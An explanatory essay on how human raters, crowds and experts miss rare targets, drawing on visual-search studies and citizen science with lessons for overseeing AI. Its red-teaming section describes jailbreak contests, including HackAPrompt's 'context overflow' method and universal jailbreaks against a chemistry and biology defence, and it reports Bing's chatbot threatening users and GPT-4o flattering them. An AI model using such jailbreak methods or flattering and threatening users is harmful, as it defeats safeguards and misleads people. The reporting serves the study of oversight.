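
### The low-prevalence effect

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2005. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). In a later experiment, described in *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search*, people searching X-ray images of baggage for guns and knives missed 18% of them when half the bags held a weapon and 40% when only 1% did.

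Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to detect one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change.

Signal detection theory, the usual framework for these results, explains how searchers can miss more targets even though their eyesight hasn't changed. Each image makes an impression of some strength on the searcher, who says "yes" if it passes a threshold. Targets make stronger impressions on average than other images, but the two ranges overlap. Suppose the strengths for targets and for other images follow two bell curves whose centres are 2.2 standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between them,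 the searcher misses 14% of targets and wrongly flags 14% of other images. Raising the threshold by 0.9 standard deviations increases misses to 42% and reduces false alarms to 2%.

The higher threshold makes sense if all mistakes are equally serious. Among 1,000 images with ten targets, it leads to about 27 mistakes, compared with about 136 for the halfway threshold. But it also misses more targets, which makes it a poor choice when the target is a cancer or a bomb.

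People also stop searching too soon when they rarely find anything. The baggage researchers warned participants who said "no" too quickly. The warnings added about 0.7 seconds to each "no", but people still missed 40% of weapons when 2% of bags contained one.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how specialists read the same mammograms in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where about 1% of cases had cancer, and 12% in a session where half did, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The settings differed in other ways, but the researchers thought specialists would have tried harder in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices.

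The laboratory figures may overstate the problem for AI raters. Many experiments gave people feedback after every image on whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found that this makes people more reluctant to say "yes", probably because it keeps confirming that targets are scarce. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may mean that journals favoured striking results.

Without feedback, people sometimes over-report rare things instead of missing them. David Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that people widen a category to include milder cases when examples of it become rarer. Raters who seldom learn whether they were right might therefore flag more harmless answers as an AI improves. In visual searches, though, removing feedback has mostly just weakened people's reluctance to report rare targets.

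### Rare kinds of target

Targets can be common overall while particular kinds are extremely rare. In the phone game Airport Scanner, players search X-ray images of luggage for 78 banned items. Thirty of these items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted them only 27% of the times they appeared, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

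About half the bags contained something banned (Medical Xpress, *Screeners miss the really rare stuff*, 2013), so the players were not simply bored by a long run of empty bags. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, found that detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each halving of the frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. Players also had less practice at recognising the rare items, which may explain part of the gap.

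The game resembles the work of AI raters more closely than a search for a single target does. A rater may see factual mistakes all day and be good at catching them, yet see an answer that manipulates the user only once in several thousand. Good results on common faults would be little evidence that the rater would catch the manipulative answer.

### Why a majority vote can make it worse

If each person catches a target with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The difference between the group and one person is

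p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below one half, as Condorcet's theorem implies. If each person catches 40% of targets, a majority of three catches 35%, a majority of seven 29% and a majority of 101 about 2%.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an earlier experiment in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous. The students knew what share of the images showed blasts, and they received no feedback after the practice rounds. When that share was 10%, individuals missed an average of 51.1% of the blasts. The researchers then drew random groups of one, three, five and seven judgments for each image and took the majority, and the miss rate rose as the groups grew.

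When 25% of images showed blasts, larger groups missed fewer of them because most individuals caught them. At 90%, the problem reversed, with individuals wrongly flagging more than half of the healthy cells and larger groups flagging even more.

A project can flag an item even when fewer than half of its raters do. The table below assumes seven independent raters who each catch 40% of targets and wrongly flag 2% of other items. They judge 100,000 items, of which 100 are targets.

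| "Yes" votes needed to flag an item | Targets found, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | about 13,200 |
| 2 | 84 | about 785 |
| 3 | 58 | about 26 |
| 4 (a majority) | 29 | fewer than 1 |

Lowering the requirement from four votes to two almost triples the number of targets found and leaves experts fewer than 900 flagged items to check. The Space Warps rule would reach a similar result by itself if given these error rates. A "yes" from one of these raters multiplies the odds of a target by 20, while a "no" divides them by 1.6. Two "yes" votes therefore outweigh five "no" votes, and together the seven votes raise the odds about 34-fold.

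Real gains would be smaller if raters miss the same targets. If two people each missed 40% of weapons independently, both would miss only 16%. But when two people separately checked the same bags in the baggage research, the share that both missed was only slightly lower than the share that a single person missed, so the extra misses caused by rarity were not independent.

Other experiments suggest that a second look helps with some targets and not others. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues showed people the same displays twice and found that most misses were random (*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, 2024), so a person who overlooked a target once might well find it the next time. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (2026) reports an exception for faint targets. When a display held two clear targets, people made a miss on both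 viewings 4.8% of the time, about what chance would produce, compared with 17.8% when one of the two was faint. Extra raters should therefore catch many obvious faults that one person missed, but fewer of the subtle ones.

### A field experiment with gold items

Epping and colleagues then tried to reduce misses on DiagnosUs, a website where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. They recruited 290 people and divided the site's users at random into four groups. Everyone judged blood cells, and 20% of the unlabelled images showed blasts. One image in three was a gold item, which came with feedback and counted towards the prizes.

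In some groups, 20% of the gold items showed blasts, the same share as in the real images, while in others 50% did. Some people answered yes or no, and others used a slider to give the probability of a blast.

With 20% of gold items positive, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts and wrongly flagged about 10% to 15% of the other cells. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms, bringing the two error rates much closer together, both for individuals and for crowds of nine. The real images had not changed, so the difference came from what the gold items led people to expect.

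Asking for probabilities made little difference to individuals, but it helped crowds when blasts were rare among the gold items. Crowds of nine that answered yes or no missed 28% of blasts, and crowds that gave probabilities missed far fewer. Averaging probabilities keeps some of the doubt that a majority vote loses. If six people put the chance of a blast at 40% and three put it at 80%, the majority would vote "no", but the average is 53%.

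The largest improvement came from correcting the crowd's answer afterwards. The researchers used a formula that turns a stated probability p into a corrected one, q:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β.

Here α stretches or compresses the answers and β shifts them all up or down. Software sets both numbers so the corrected answers fit the known truth on the gold items.

Epping and colleagues first corrected each person's answers separately, which made detection worse. Individuals now missed about 60% of blasts, though their false alarms fell to about 3%. Averaging nine corrected answers still missed around 55%. In one of these averaged datasets, the crowd gave some images a 29% to 43% probability of showing blasts, and about three-quarters of those images did.

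The researchers then also corrected the averages. For illustration, with α at 1 and β at 1.67, an average of 36% would rise to 75%, so the crowd would now flag the image. An average of 10% would rise only to 37% and stay below the cut-off. After this correction, crowds missed about 9% of blasts and wrongly flagged about 3% of other cells, and larger crowds missed fewer blasts.

An average needs this correction partly because it ignores how evidence from different people adds up. Suppose blasts make up 20% of images, and nine people independently put the chance of a blast in a particular image at 40%. Each has seen some evidence of a blast, and their combined evidence is much stronger than any one person's, but their average is still 40%.

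In 1,000 images like these, the corrected crowd would find 182 blasts and raise 24 false alarms. If it kept the same error rates when one item in a thousand was a target, it would raise about 33 false alarms for each target it found. The experiment did not test such rare targets.

Image classifiers trained on the crowd's yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, only slightly fewer than the 28% the labels had missed. Reward models can inherit raters' oversights in the same way.

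Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of gold items. One would contain targets at their real rate, to measure how well people do in ordinary work. The other would contain more targets and be used to give people feedback. A company that used only the enriched set could easily overestimate what share of its crowd's flags would be correct.

### Planted targets help with what they resemble

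Airport security already plants targets in real work. Threat Image Projection software adds images of weapons to X-rays of travellers' bags and notifies screeners when they find a planted one. Agencies use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. When the researchers mixed in displays that all contained a T and followed each with feedback, students found more of the real Ts. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

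In a second experiment, a new group of students looked for a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. In a third experiment, with another new group, four-fifths of the planted targets were of one kind, and the overall share of real targets that people found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often. They did not search the displays more thoroughly.

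Space Warps may have benefited from the same effect. After a volunteer's first 60 tiles, about one tile in twenty held a simulated lens, which made lenses seem roughly 200 times as common as they were. But the simulations shown to volunteers left out the faintest arcs, and Becker and colleagues' results suggest that practice on bright arcs might do little to help volunteers spot faint ones.

Planting many false citations should help AI raters notice false citations, but it may not help them notice kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

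Another remedy is to ask people which item most resembles the target, rather than whether a target is present. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which this made the low-prevalence effect disappear. But people then pick something from every display, including those with no target. When other researchers added a yes-or-no question about the chosen item, the effect returned.

A developer could ask raters to pick the most worrying answer in each batch of 20 and pass it to an expert without deciding whether it is dangerous. The expert would then see 5% of all answers. If one answer in a thousand were dangerous and the raters always picked it, about one in 50 of the answers the expert saw would be dangerous. Dangerous answers would still be rare enough for the expert to start missing them.

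### Discoveries without a category

Gold items, votes and corrections all require someone to define the target in advance, but Galaxy Zoo's best-known discoveries were things its designers had not thought to ask about.

In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, was classifying galaxies for the project when she noticed a blue smudge near one of them. No button on the page described it, so she asked about it on the project's forum. Astronomers then pointed telescopes at the object, which became known as Hanny's Voorwerp, after the Dutch word for "object". They concluded that it was a huge cloud of gas lit by a quasar in the neighbouring galaxy, and that the quasar had since faded.

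A group of volunteers found the Green Peas when they noticed small, round, bright green objects and collected more than a hundred of them in a forum thread, as Cardamone, Schawinski and colleagues (2009) describe in *Galaxy Zoo Green Peas*. The survey's software had labelled most of them as stars. But the survey had also recorded their spectra, which break light down by wavelength, and these showed that the objects were galaxies coloured green by glowing oxygen.

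Cardamone and colleagues compared the volunteers' collection with 10,000 ordinary galaxies and 9,500 quasars to find which colour combinations set the Peas apart. They then used those combinations to search the survey's spectra by computer and found 251 Peas. The software had classified 215 of these as stars. Most of the Peas they could study closely were small galaxies forming stars at an exceptional rate.

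Adding up votes would not have revealed either discovery. A Pea is round and has no spiral arms, so correct answers to Galaxy Zoo's questions would have made it look unremarkable. The volunteers needed somewhere to write "what is this?", and other people had to recognise the description and add their own examples. Cardamone said, in a remark Discover reprinted from SPACE.com, that even someone who looked through 10,000 images would have seen only a few Peas and not realised they formed a class.

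The scientists also had to read the forum and be able to check what they found there. According to Skymania, Chris Lintott, who leads Galaxy Zoo, said that professionals investigated the Peas only after volunteers asked about them. Checking was easy because the scientists already had the spectra. Once they could describe a Pea by its colour, a computer could find the rest.

Long familiarity with a subject, like a large crowd, can help catch rare events. In 2009 Anthony Wesley, an amateur astronomer in Australia, spotted a new dark scar near Jupiter's south pole, where an object had struck the planet. Marshall and colleagues, in their review of citizen astronomy, say that amateurs who know one planet or patch of sky extremely well can notice changes immediately. AI raters who work with one model for months might similarly learn what is normal for it.

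These stories show that untrained people can find things nobody asked them to look for, but not how often they do, because nobody knows how many oddities the volunteers missed. The Voorwerp and the Peas also had unusual colours that anyone could see, whereas an AI answer that omits an important warning may look ordinary.

### Public red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Several organisations have opened it to the public. Participants create rare cases instead of waiting for them to appear, as ordinary raters do.

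At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models. Each participant had 50 minutes and a list of challenges, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number or state false information as fact. In a larger contest, which Andy Zou and colleagues reported in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. More than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded, or about 3%.

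Most of these successes were examples of failures the organisers had already described. But open competition can produce new methods. In HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, about 2,800 people submitted more than 600,000 prompts. One challenge was to make ChatGPT produce an exact phrase and nothing else, which was difficult because it kept adding comments. Participants solved this by making their prompts so long that the model had room only for the phrase. Sander Schulhoff and colleagues, who ran the contest, named the method "context overflow".

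Red-teaming does not need a majority, since one person who finds a working attack can show it to everyone else. If each participant independently has probability p of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of n people finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of spotting a rare event, the chance that at least one person spots it is 60% in a crowd of 183 and 82% in a crowd of 339. Under a majority vote, the same crowds would have almost no chance of catching it.

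Anthropic used crowds to test a defence against dangerous chemistry and biology questions. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get past the defence on every test question. Nobody found one. In February 2025 the company opened a revised version to the public. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. The two versions of the defence differed, so crowd size alone may not explain the results. Still, the second test shows why a few thousand hours without a success is weak evidence that no attack exists.

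People also have to recognise when they have succeeded. That was easy when the goal was an exact phrase or a hidden number. Subtly biased advice from a model gives no such clear signal, and participants in a 50-minute session may not notice the bias.

### Reports from ordinary users

Users outnumber the participants in any organised test, and they try things testers did not plan. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023. Within about a week, people had published conversations in which the chatbot threatened them or declared its love for them. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the system, and that it had not fully foreseen people chatting with it for entertainment. The company then limited each conversation to five exchanges.

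These reports resemble posts on the Galaxy Zoo forum. People described in their own words what had surprised them, others recognised the pattern, and the developer could check its records. But users found the behaviour after release, when it could already affect them.

OpenAI gave testers' free-form comments too little weight when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version did well in automated tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it, but a few expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. Within days, users were posting examples of the chatbot praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything, and the company withdrew the update. It later said that it should have paid more attention to the testers and that it had no test specifically for excessive agreement.

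The trial users also had no category for this fault, and many may have enjoyed the flattery. Their approval counted against the few people who noticed a problem. A Galaxy Zoo scientist could ignore the vote fractions and investigate one strange object, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge which of many odd comments should outweigh a good average.

### Mass searches that failed

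Large crowds have also failed to find a known target. After the adventurer Steve Fossett disappeared while flying over Nevada in September 2007, tens of thousands of people examined satellite and aerial images of the area through Amazon Mechanical Turk, but they did not find his plane. A hiker found Fossett's identity cards in California about a year later. Major Cynthia Ryan of the Civil Air Patrol, which took part in the search, said the online effort had been more of a hindrance than a help, because emails from people who thought they had seen the plane filled her inbox during critical days.

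Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014. The satellite company DigitalGlobe put images of the sea on its website Tomnod and asked the public to mark possible wreckage, oil slicks and life rafts. Software picked out places that several volunteers had marked independently, and the company's analysts examined those. About eight million people took part.

The early images showed waters near the plane's last known position, between Malaysia and Vietnam. Investigators later concluded from satellite signals that it flew on for hours and came down in the southern Indian Ocean, thousands of kilometres away. DigitalGlobe added images of that ocean, but the volunteers found no confirmed wreckage there either. The first confirmed piece was found on a beach on the island of Réunion in July 2015.

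How much a failed search reveals depends on where people looked as well as how well they looked. Suppose an area has a 10% chance of containing the wreckage, and the crowd would find it 80% of the time if it were there. Finding nothing lowers the chance for that area to about 2%, but raises the chance that the wreckage is elsewhere only from 90% to about 98%. Adding another million volunteers to search the same area would hardly change either number.

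Public tests of AI have the same limitation. If all the participants write in English and hold short conversations, their failure to find a fault is weak evidence about long conversations in other languages. Organisers could plant known faults to measure how many the crowd catches in the material it sees, but that would not show whether the crowd was given the right material. Pictures of floating wreckage could have tested Tomnod's volunteers in the same way, without revealing that the plane had gone down in a different ocean.

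## How reliable are the experts who settle hard cases?

Experts make the final ruling on hard cases and supply many of the answers that projects use to score volunteers. If those answers are wrong, a project may accept false discoveries and mark down the volunteers who were right.

### Crowds and experts in the Serengeti

Snapshot Serengeti allows an unusually direct comparison between a crowd and experts. Its researchers placed 225 automatic cameras in Serengeti National Park in Tanzania, and by 2013 they had taken 1.2 million sets of one to three photographs. Volunteers on the project's website chose from 48 species and groups of animals or pressed "nothing here". They had no "I don't know" button because people had overused one in an early trial (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015, *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*).

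The website retired an image if its first five viewers all saw nothing, if ten people in total saw nothing, or if ten people named the same species. Otherwise it kept showing the image until 25 people had named an animal. Every vote counted equally, and the species with the most votes won even without a majority. If seven people chose wildebeest, five chose buffalo and three chose topi (an antelope), the answer was wildebeest.

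*A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) checked the results on 3,829 randomly chosen images. Individual volunteers were right about 85% of the time, individual experts 96.6% and the crowd 97.9%. Experts who look through thousands of photographs get tired and sometimes click on the wrong animal, and voting removes most of these mistakes.

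The crowd's lead over a single expert is small, and it depends on how the team made its answer key. Two of the researchers made the final decision when an expert disagreed with the crowd or found an image difficult. When the expert and the crowd agreed, usually nobody checked the image again, so a mistake they shared counted as correct for both. The test also left out images in which the crowd saw more than one species. In an earlier test that included them, the crowd matched the experts on 96.6% of 4,149 images. In about 30% of the mismatches, the crowd had named only one of two species.

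Accuracy also varied widely between species. The crowd identified giraffes and hippopotamuses perfectly, but it was right on only 70% of jackals and 50% of aardwolves, which are small relatives of the hyena. It had no trouble with some uncommon animals, such as porcupines, because they look like nothing else. Among the species that people did confuse, the rarer ones had more misses and more false reports. Swanson and colleagues suggest this is because volunteers get little practice with rare animals and are especially eager to report them.

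When a species is rare, even a small error rate can make a large share of its reported sightings false. The crowd labelled 5,303 sets of photographs as spotted hyenas and 115 as striped hyenas. If it had mistaken 1% of the spotted hyenas for striped ones, nearly half of the 115 labels would be wrong. Accuracy on striped hyenas and a few other very rare species stayed low even with 30 volunteers per image.

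Disagreement among the volunteers did show which answers an expert should check. The researchers measured it with an index called evenness,

−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) / ln S,

where S is the number of species that volunteers named and each p is one species' share of the votes. The index is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes split equally. A nine-to-one split scores 0.47, and the wildebeest example scores 0.95. The crowd was right on 99.8% of images that scored below 0.5, compared with 85% of those above.

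### Reviews of many projects

Most volunteer projects have weaker results. *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data* (Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues, 2017) collected 1,363 comparisons from 63 environmental studies between volunteers' data and reference data, which came mostly from professionals. Agreement was at least 80% in 55% of the comparisons that measured percentage agreement, and correlation was at least 0.5 in 51% of those that measured correlation. In 62% of the significance tests, volunteers and professionals did not differ significantly, but a small study can easily miss a real difference.

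Even so, 73% of the studies' abstracts described the volunteers' data in positive terms. *The academic impact of Open Science* (2025) similarly counted 46 studies that rated volunteers' data at least as good as professionals', 24 with mixed or neutral results and eight that rated it worse. Researchers differ on how much accuracy is enough, so they can judge data favourably even when agreement is quite modest.

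Few of the studies in the 2017 review resemble Snapshot Serengeti. Many had fewer than 50 participants, and only two had more than 1,000, so they provide little evidence about large online crowds. They also treat the professionals as correct.

### Which bird records eBird questions

eBird can't show most sightings to 25 people, because the bird has flown away and often nobody photographed it. It relies instead on its filters, the limits that local volunteers set for each species and time of year. The volunteers revise these limits as birds' ranges change, in some regions every week, and the software then rechecks all earlier records from that region.

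Reviewers can also adjust the limits for who is likely to be reporting. *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations*, from the Vermont Center for Ecostudies, gives the example of the Red-headed Woodpecker, which beginners often confuse with the more common Red-bellied Woodpecker. Reviewers may tighten the Red-headed Woodpecker's limit during events that attract new birdwatchers.

Reviewers want more evidence for rarer birds, and eBird warns that sometimes only a clear photograph or recording is enough. Most decisions are quick. *Improving Data Quality in eBird* reports that by 2018 reviewers had spent more than 190,000 hours on almost 23 million records, or about 30 seconds per record.

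In 2017, Streby and three anonymous colleagues tested this system by submitting 19,491 invented sightings from 196 fake accounts, as they report in *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*. All 19,296 sightings that fitted the filters entered the database. About a third of the 195 that did not fit the filters received no apparent scrutiny in the following months.

Streby and colleagues accuse eBird of confirmation bias, saying it accepts false records of expected sightings and rejects true records of unexpected ones. Their experiment supports the first charge, because the filters test only whether a record is plausible. It can't support the second, because the team invented the unusual sightings too, so any reviewer who rejected one was right. The experiment also doesn't measure how many genuine contributors submit false records.

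### Experts who grade the same image twice

The lens-grading experiment by Rojas and colleagues, in which weighting the graders made no difference, also tested how consistent experts are. Of its 55 participants, 47 worked in lensing research, from master's students to professors, and eight were citizen scientists. They graded 1,489 images as "certain lens", "probable lens", "probably not lens" or "very unlikely". The team gave them no tutorial, because researchers don't get one in real searches.

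The images included 105 duplicates, placed at random points. Graders gave the same answer the second time in 73% of cases. Most of the other answers changed by one step, and only about 2% changed by more. Graders were least consistent on the middle grades, repeating about three in five. Even those who called themselves "very confident" repeated their firmest verdicts only about three-quarters of the time.

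Skill varied widely between graders. Some found about 60% of the lenses with few false alarms, while more cautious ones found half as many. But academic rank, years in the field and confidence did not predict who would do well. So a team has little reason to expect better answers from letting its most senior member settle disputes.

To see how many graders a project needs, the researchers converted the four grades to scores of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. They drew random teams of different sizes and compared each team's average score with the average from everyone who had graded the image. The table shows the typical difference on borderline images, those with an overall score between 0.3 and 0.8.

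| Graders in the team | Typical difference from the whole group |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.12 |
| 6 | under 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.07 |
| 15 | under 0.05 |

With two graders, the typical difference is half the distance between neighbouring grades. Six graders bring it below 0.1, and each further reduction takes many more graders. Some earlier lens searches used only three graders.

These figures measure stability, but a stable score can be wrong. The images included 11 confirmed lenses that are clear in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. In the blurrier pictures taken from the ground, the arcs merge with the light of the galaxy in front, and the group classified these lenses as non-lenses, although a computer program gave some of them high scores.

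The experts' positive verdicts were more reliable. No image in the non-lens sets had an average score above 0.3. But the researchers had not deliberately included spiral or ring galaxies, which often fool people in real searches.

### An expert with too many candidates

One unusual expert can distort a search if the rules give a single vote enough power. *Euclid* (Acevedo Barroso, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2024) describes how 41 lensing experts, in two separate teams, searched 12,086 images from the Euclid telescope's early observations. Members of the first team looked at pages of small images and clicked on anything that might be a lens. Any image that even one person picked could go forward for closer inspection.

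The other members of that team picked an average of 106 images each. Expert number 1 picked 15 standard deviations more than that average, which implies roughly 1,600 images. Forecasts suggested that only about six lenses would be bright enough to appear in the sample, so nearly all of these picks must have been false alarms. The researchers removed this expert's votes, which halved the number of images that only one person had picked.

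In the second team, another expert later graded 673 of 691 images positively. The researchers kept those votes. By then an image needed support from about half the graders, so one generous grader could rarely change the outcome.

Working from the same images, the first team also ended up with almost twice as many candidates in the top two grades as the second. The second team had viewed the images one at a time from the start and seems to have rejected more of them early on as a result, so the method of viewing may have mattered as much as who was looking.

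The combined votes put 16 candidates in the top two grades. The researchers then tried to reproduce each one with a computer model of a gravitational lens. The models supported five candidates, ruled out five and left six undecided. The team judged the models partly by eye, so this check also involved expert opinion.

Experts' best candidates did better in a 2022 study by Tran and colleagues, which Rojas and colleagues cite. Tran's team tested 79 candidates by using their light to measure distances. They confirmed 53 as lenses and definitely ruled out only four. Most of the rest were still likely to be lenses.

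### Rare birds in a quiz about common ones

Experts can also be too ready to see something unusual. In *Seeing rare birds where there are none*, Bouillard, White and colleagues gave 2,697 people an online quiz with four pictures of each of six common British birds, such as the robin and the house sparrow. Participants rated their own expertise from 1 to 5 and typed each bird's name.

People's ratings of their own expertise were a good guide to their overall accuracy. Those who called themselves novices identified 35% of the pictures, while those who gave themselves the top rating identified 95%. But 113 people, or 4.2%, named at least one species that is rare in Britain or has never lived wild there, even though the quiz's title described the birds as common. On average, they rated their expertise higher than the others did.

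People who know more species can make mistakes that novices can't, because a novice who doesn't know that the Red-flanked Bluetail exists can't report one. Bouillard and colleagues suspect that overconfidence also contributes to the errors. One of the wrong answers was the Scottish Crossbill, which nobody can identify by sight alone. People with an outside qualification, such as a licence to ring birds, were no more likely than others to name a rare species.

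This supports eBird's practice of asking experienced birdwatchers for evidence of unusual sightings. Giving self-declared experts extra weight would improve a project's records of common birds but might worsen its records of rare ones.

### Expert answers as the standard for AI raters

Tests of AI oversight also need a source of correct answers. In a sandwiching experiment, for example, experts score the non-experts' answers, so the experts' mistakes affect how good the non-experts appear to be.

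Suppose an expert gives wrong answers to a share e of yes-or-no questions, and a crowd is right with probability a, independently of the expert. The crowd will agree with the expert at a rate of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If the expert is wrong 10% of the time, a perfect crowd graded against the expert's answers scores only 90%. A crowd that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. The expert's mistakes make both crowds look worse than they are and shrink the difference between them from five points to four.

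Mistakes that a crowd shares with the expert inflate the crowd's score. If the expert is right 90% of the time, a crowd that makes exactly the same errors would score 100% while also being right only 90% of the time. A developer who trained raters to agree with one expert could produce such a crowd without noticing.

In Snapshot Serengeti, experts who counted the animals in the same photograph agreed 74% of the time. If they agreed only when both were right, and made their mistakes independently, each would be right about 86% of the time, since 0.86 × 0.86 is 0.74. A perfect crowd would then match a single expert on 86% of photographs. The real crowd's typical count matched the expert's on 75%, so under the same assumptions it would be right about 87% of the time.

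A photograph contains a definite number of animals, even if nobody can see them all, but some judgments about AI are less clear-cut. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines proposals to have AI agents do the research needed to make later AI systems safe. It contrasts tasks that have a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem, with "fuzzy" tasks on which reasonable experts may disagree. One fuzzy task is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether its successor is secretly pursuing its own goals.

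Debate and task decomposition are meant to reduce such questions to smaller ones that a person can answer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these methods assume one person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. They argue that some of these questions will remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree. Splitting up the work could still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but in their view, how often that is true of alignment research is an open question.

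The paper supports its claim with examples and does not measure how often experts disagree. The lens results still make the claim plausible, because specialists contradicted themselves on a quarter of the repeats even though every image either contained a lens or did not.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to test oversight methods. The first uses tasks that experts can judge easily and non-experts can't, and treats the experts' answers as correct. The formula above applies to this test, so the test works best where experts rarely disagree. The second uses finished research whose results the AI could not have seen in training. Its answers depend less on expert opinion because later work has already settled them.

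### When to use several experts

One expert is usually enough when the evidence is clear and someone can easily correct a mistake later. A developer should use more when the crowd is divided or when a wrong ruling could lead to the release of a dangerous system. Several experts should also judge each gold item, because a mistake there affects the score of every rater who sees the item, and those scores may change the weight of thousands of other votes.

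Asking two experts first, and adding more only when they disagree, reduces the number of experts needed. If each is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, independently of the other, they will agree on 82% of items and be right on about 99% of those. Adding four experts to each of the other 18% would bring the total for those items to six, the number that gave fairly stable scores on borderline lenses. The average would be about 2.7 experts per item.

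The calculation fails if the experts influence one another. They should answer before they see the crowd's answer or another expert's, and Rojas and colleagues advise teams not to defer to senior members. Experts should also review a random sample of the items on which the crowd agreed. The Snapshot Serengeti researchers made their final rulings mainly on disagreements and difficult images, so they could easily have missed mistakes that an expert and the crowd both made.

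More experts won't help when all of them lack the same information. The 11 lenses that Rojas and colleagues' graders rejected showed up only in sharper pictures. For an AI's work, the equivalent might be running the program or tracing a claim to its original source. If experts still disagree, the developer can leave the item out of the gold set, or keep it and record the split.

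## How can machines, volunteers and experts share the work?

A project can assign several experts to each doubtful item only if few items reach them. Volunteers can screen out most of the other items, but the largest collections are now too big even for volunteers, so many projects use software to screen items first.

### A lens search in three stages

*The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A* (Walmsley, Holloway and colleagues, 2025) describes the first systematic search for lenses in images from the Euclid telescope's main survey. The team had about six weeks to search 63 square degrees of sky.

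| Stage | Galaxies | Judged by |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a cut for brightness and shape | 1,086,556 | Five AI models |
| Sent to volunteers | 115,329 | About 1,800 volunteers |
| Sent to experts | 7,362 | 61 professional astronomers |
| Accepted as definite or probable lenses | 497 | |

The volunteers saw about 78,000 of the galaxies the models ranked highest, plus 40,000 the team picked at random from the whole million. Some galaxies were in both groups. Space Warps combined their votes with its usual rule, and about ten experts then graded each image that went forward.

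The models could not have done the job alone. If a model wrongly flags one galaxy in a thousand, a search of a million galaxies produces about 1,000 false alarms, which experts can check by eye. A search of 100 million produces about 100,000, too many for experts to check.

*The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine E* (2025) compares the models with the volunteers on the random galaxies. With thresholds set so that each found half of the lenses, 68% of the volunteers' picks were lenses, compared with 7.3% of the best model's. The typical volunteer had seen 12 training images, while the best model had learned from about 90 million answers by Galaxy Zoo volunteers before it was trained on lenses. The 68% is a rough figure because the random galaxies included few lenses, but the gap is very large.

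Volunteers could not have done the job alone either. A random 100,000 galaxies would contain only about 70 lenses. The same paper forecast that in a survey 36 times as large, the models' 100,000 top-ranked galaxies would contain about 9,100. Combining the models with volunteers also raised the share of all lenses found from 25% to 52%, when the researchers set the threshold so that half of the picks were lenses.

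Most of the galaxies the experts saw did not need the volunteers' approval first. The team sent each model's top 1,000 galaxies directly to the experts, a total of 4,712 after removing overlaps. Volunteers judged the same images separately. The experts saw another 2,650 galaxies because volunteers had rated them highly.

This arrangement gave the team a check on the volunteers, who had rejected 8 of the 497 accepted lenses. The true miss rate is probably higher than that figure of under 2%. Experts normally never saw what the volunteers rejected, so nearly all the misses the team could count were among images the models had ranked highly.

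### Stopping early on easy images

Retirement rules saved the volunteers a lot of work. Each image started with a 0.05% probability of containing a lens. The software stopped showing it once at least six people had judged it and the probability had fallen below 1 in 100,000. Volunteers kept seeing images that stayed above that limit until those images had 30 votes. Because most images plainly contained no lens, images received only 7.2 votes on average. Walmsley and colleagues estimate that automatic retirement made the project 20% to 30% more efficient than earlier projects without it.

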